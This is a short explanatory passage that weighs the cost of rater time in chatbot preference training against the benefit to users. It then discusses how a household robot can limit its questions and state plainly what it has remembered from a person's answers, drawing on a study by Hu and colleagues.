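Raters spend time answering the questions, but a chatbot's mistakes affect its users. The 556 hours in the illustration would be offset if the answers saved a million users two seconds each. That is a small saving per user, but no experiment has yet shown that asking raters about alternatives achieves it, or that it does more good than the 35,000 extra comparisons. A company could start with the 28-hour sample and compare the resulting model with one trained on about 1,750 extra comparisons, which would take the same time.

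A household robot can decide more easily whether to ask a question, because the person who answers also benefits from a better choice of peanuts. It can let that person set a limit on questions, pause them when busy, and see what their answers changed. One participant in Hu and colleagues' study complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. A reply such as "I'll stop assuming you dislike the plain pack" would let the person correct a misunderstanding and judge whether the next question is worth answering.
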